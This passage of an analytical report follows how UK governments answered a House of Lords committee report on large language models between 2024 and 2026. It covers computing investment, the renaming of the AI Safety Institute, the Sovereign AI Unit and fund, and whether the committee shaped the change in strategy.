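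Stowell made a similar point in a letter to Donelan the same day. She said that the shift had happened between April 2023 and January 2024, and that ministers had conceived many of the initiatives in the reply before then. Donelan answered on 16 May that the government had introduced many of them over the past year. Neither letter included a dated list of the initiatives, which could have settled the question.

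Stowell nevertheless welcomed the government's work on start-ups, computing and safety tests, and found more common ground than the government's first comment to the media had suggested. She was much less satisfied with its answers on copyright, competition and regulatory capture. She also asked again whether the government's system for funding AI research left a few leading universities short of money and more dependent on foreign funders. Donelan had admitted in April that public money for doctoral training centres would support fewer students because of inflation and higher stipends, but hoped private funding would make up the difference. In May, Donelan denied that the system created a funding gap.

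In its April reply, the government rejected a sovereign LLM as "not suitable", and perhaps not feasible, while the market was so immature. It would instead improve open access models for its own use and keep the question under review. This was reasonable given the likely cost and how quickly models were improving. But the committee had asked for a study of the options, and the government gave only a conclusion, with no figures.

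UK Parliament published Donelan's last letter on 23 May, the day after the Prime Minister called a general election.

### Labour's answer in November 2024

Twelve peers spoke when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. The debate did not commit the government to anything. Much of it concerned copyright and the risks of AI, but several speakers mainly wanted ministers to be more ambitious. According to Hansard, Stowell said that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain. She also criticised Labour for cancelling the exascale computer planned for Edinburgh. Lord Ranger complained that ministers were leaving "a trail of breadcrumbs" about future regulation, so companies could not tell what to expect.

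Baroness Wheatcroft asked for fresh thinking on a sovereign LLM. Lord Knight supported the idea for public services, but wondered whether Britain had missed its chance to develop frontier models and should build on other companies' models. Lord Tarassenko, who had the most detailed plan, proposed a group of medium-sized models trained on linked NHS records, scans and test results. NHS staff would use them for free, while researchers and companies would pay, and he expected the scheme to cover its costs within five years. He declared an interest as a director of a company that uses AI in healthcare. His plan has a clearer purpose than a general government chatbot, because the NHS has data that commercial developers cannot collect from the web. But he did not say how much the scheme would cost to start.

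Lord Vallance called the report excellent and said the government wanted to seize the opportunities of AI. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford was writing an action plan, and new machines in Bristol and Cambridge would increase the AI Research Resource's capacity thirtyfold. Vallance warned peers not to confuse exascale computing with computing for AI. Exascale machines are often built for precise scientific simulations, such as weather forecasts, while training AI depends on many specialised chips that can work with less precise arithmetic. Stowell accepted the point but said that cancelling a promised computer still sent a mixed message. Vallance called models based on trusted British data a crucial subject but did not commit to building one.

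The table compares the Conservative government's May 2024 reply with Vallance's speech on the committee's ten headline recommendations, with a separate row for the sovereign LLM.

| Recommendation | Conservatives | Labour | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare quickly | Accepted | Accepted | Too vague to test |
| Guard against regulatory capture and make competition an explicit aim | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Neither adopted the explicit aim for AI |
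| Review the security of open models without stifling competition | Partly accepted | Not answered | Donelan promised to protect useful open-source work |
| Rebalance strategy towards opportunity | Declined | Accepted | Donelan said the strategy was already balanced |
| Boost computing power, skills and university spin-outs | Accepted | Partly accepted | Labour had cancelled the Edinburgh computer |
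| Explore a sovereign LLM | Declined | Not answered | Vallance showed interest but made no commitment |
| Support copyright | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Neither decided how to change the law |
| Address immediate risks faster | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Both mostly listed existing work |
| Review catastrophic risks and require safety tests | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Both foresaw binding rules but relied on voluntary tests |
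| Empower regulators | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Neither promised the Law Commission review of liability |
| Regulate proportionately | Accepted | Accepted | Both planned to rely mainly on existing regulators |

### The action plan and public computers

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. A year later the UK Government said it had met its commitments on 38 of them. This was the government's own assessment, and several of the achievements it listed were launches or funding announcements, which are easier to deliver than economic growth. Still, the plan was much closer to the "more positive vision" the committee had requested than anything ministers published in 2023.

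The government had designated five AI Growth Zones, where it promised to help data centres with planning and power, and said the zones had generated £28.2 billion of investment. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025. Ministers committed £2 billion to expand Britain's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. They also revived plans for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, with £750 million of funding, so the cancellation that had annoyed peers was closer to a delay.

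The Institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. Together with the £100 million for its first two years, this is fairly close to the £400 million Camrose had described. Labour therefore changed the balance mostly by giving industry more money and political attention, rather than by cutting the Institute's funding.

The new strategy has done less to address the committee's other worry, dependence on a few overseas firms. Vallance's list of recent investments included more than £10 billion from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google, all American. Isambard-AI runs on chips from Nvidia, another American company. Data centres in Britain make computing power easier to obtain, but British researchers and companies still depend on American suppliers.

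### From AI safety to AI security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the Institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the Institute's work would not change. Hogarth, who by then chaired the Institute, said it had focused on security from the start.

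In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that AI systems had become much better at tasks relevant to national security over the previous 18 months. He also said that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would address bias in other ways, including the £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the Lords committee had noted in its report. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

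The renaming only partly fits the retreat from safety that the committee wanted. The committee thought immediate dangers such as fraud, cyber-attacks and abuse images deserved more attention. But it had also objected to a narrow view of safety, asked for advisers with expertise beyond security, and wanted the Institute to find ways of detecting harm to society. Dropping bias from the Institute's focus went against that advice. The Institute also did not abandon extreme risk, since Kyle warned in his letter that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them.

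### The Sovereign AI Unit

Ministers set up a Sovereign AI Unit in DSIT in 2025, with up to £500 million, to build British capability. Its first public achievement, however, was negotiating the agreement with the American developer Anthropic that Kyle announced alongside the Institute's new name.

The unit has since become an investor. Kyle's successor launched its fund in April 2026 with a speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, in which she said Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall, 2026). The fund buys stakes in British start-ups and can offer them quick visas and time on public supercomputers. According to the UK Government, it started with Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and gave six other companies supercomputer access. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced the fund's November investment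 in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London.

Investing in start-ups is a different policy from building a sovereign LLM. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* puts its usual investment at £1 million to £10 million, well below even Epoch's lowest estimate of the cost of the computing needed to train an LLM in 2023. The fund also offers a company up to a million hours on a single specialised chip, the equivalent of about a week's use of the whole of Isambard-AI. That could help a start-up a great deal, but it would not produce a rival to the leading American models. Spreading the money means one failure will not waste all of it, whereas the committee's plan would have staked a large sum on one model.

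Concern about dependence has continued to grow. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* put the government's wider plan at £1.1 billion. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* that technology executives had asked in September 2026 for £20 billion, forty times the size of the fund, and warned that Britain risked losing resilience and influence. The executives may well be right about the danger, but some of their companies presumably hope to receive the money. The following month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented support for British AI firms and protection from threats as parts of one package. In 2023 Camrose had hoped to give the two equal emphasis.

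### Why the strategy changed

None of the main government documents on the new strategy credits the Lords committee. Kyle's letter, Kendall's speech and the government's account of the action plan's first year do not mention it. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) traces the unit to the action plan. Politicians often leave out the people who influenced them, so these omissions alone are weak evidence that the committee had no influence.

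The timing and the other possible explanations matter more. Kyle commissioned the action plan in July 2024, four months before the Lords debated the report. Labour won an election that month and began looking for economic growth. International politics was also changing. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language when he renamed the Institute closely resembled the new American administration's argument against being risk-averse about AI.

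Many of the ideas were also older than the report. In February 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague had argued for a domestic capability that would make Britain less reliant on foreign suppliers, and the committee cited their work. The taskforce had promised sovereign capabilities in April 2023. The committee gathered and publicised proposals that were already circulating among politicians and advisers, so ministers could have reached much the same strategy without reading its report. The committee may have made the change easier to defend in Parliament, but there is no good evidence that the committee caused it.
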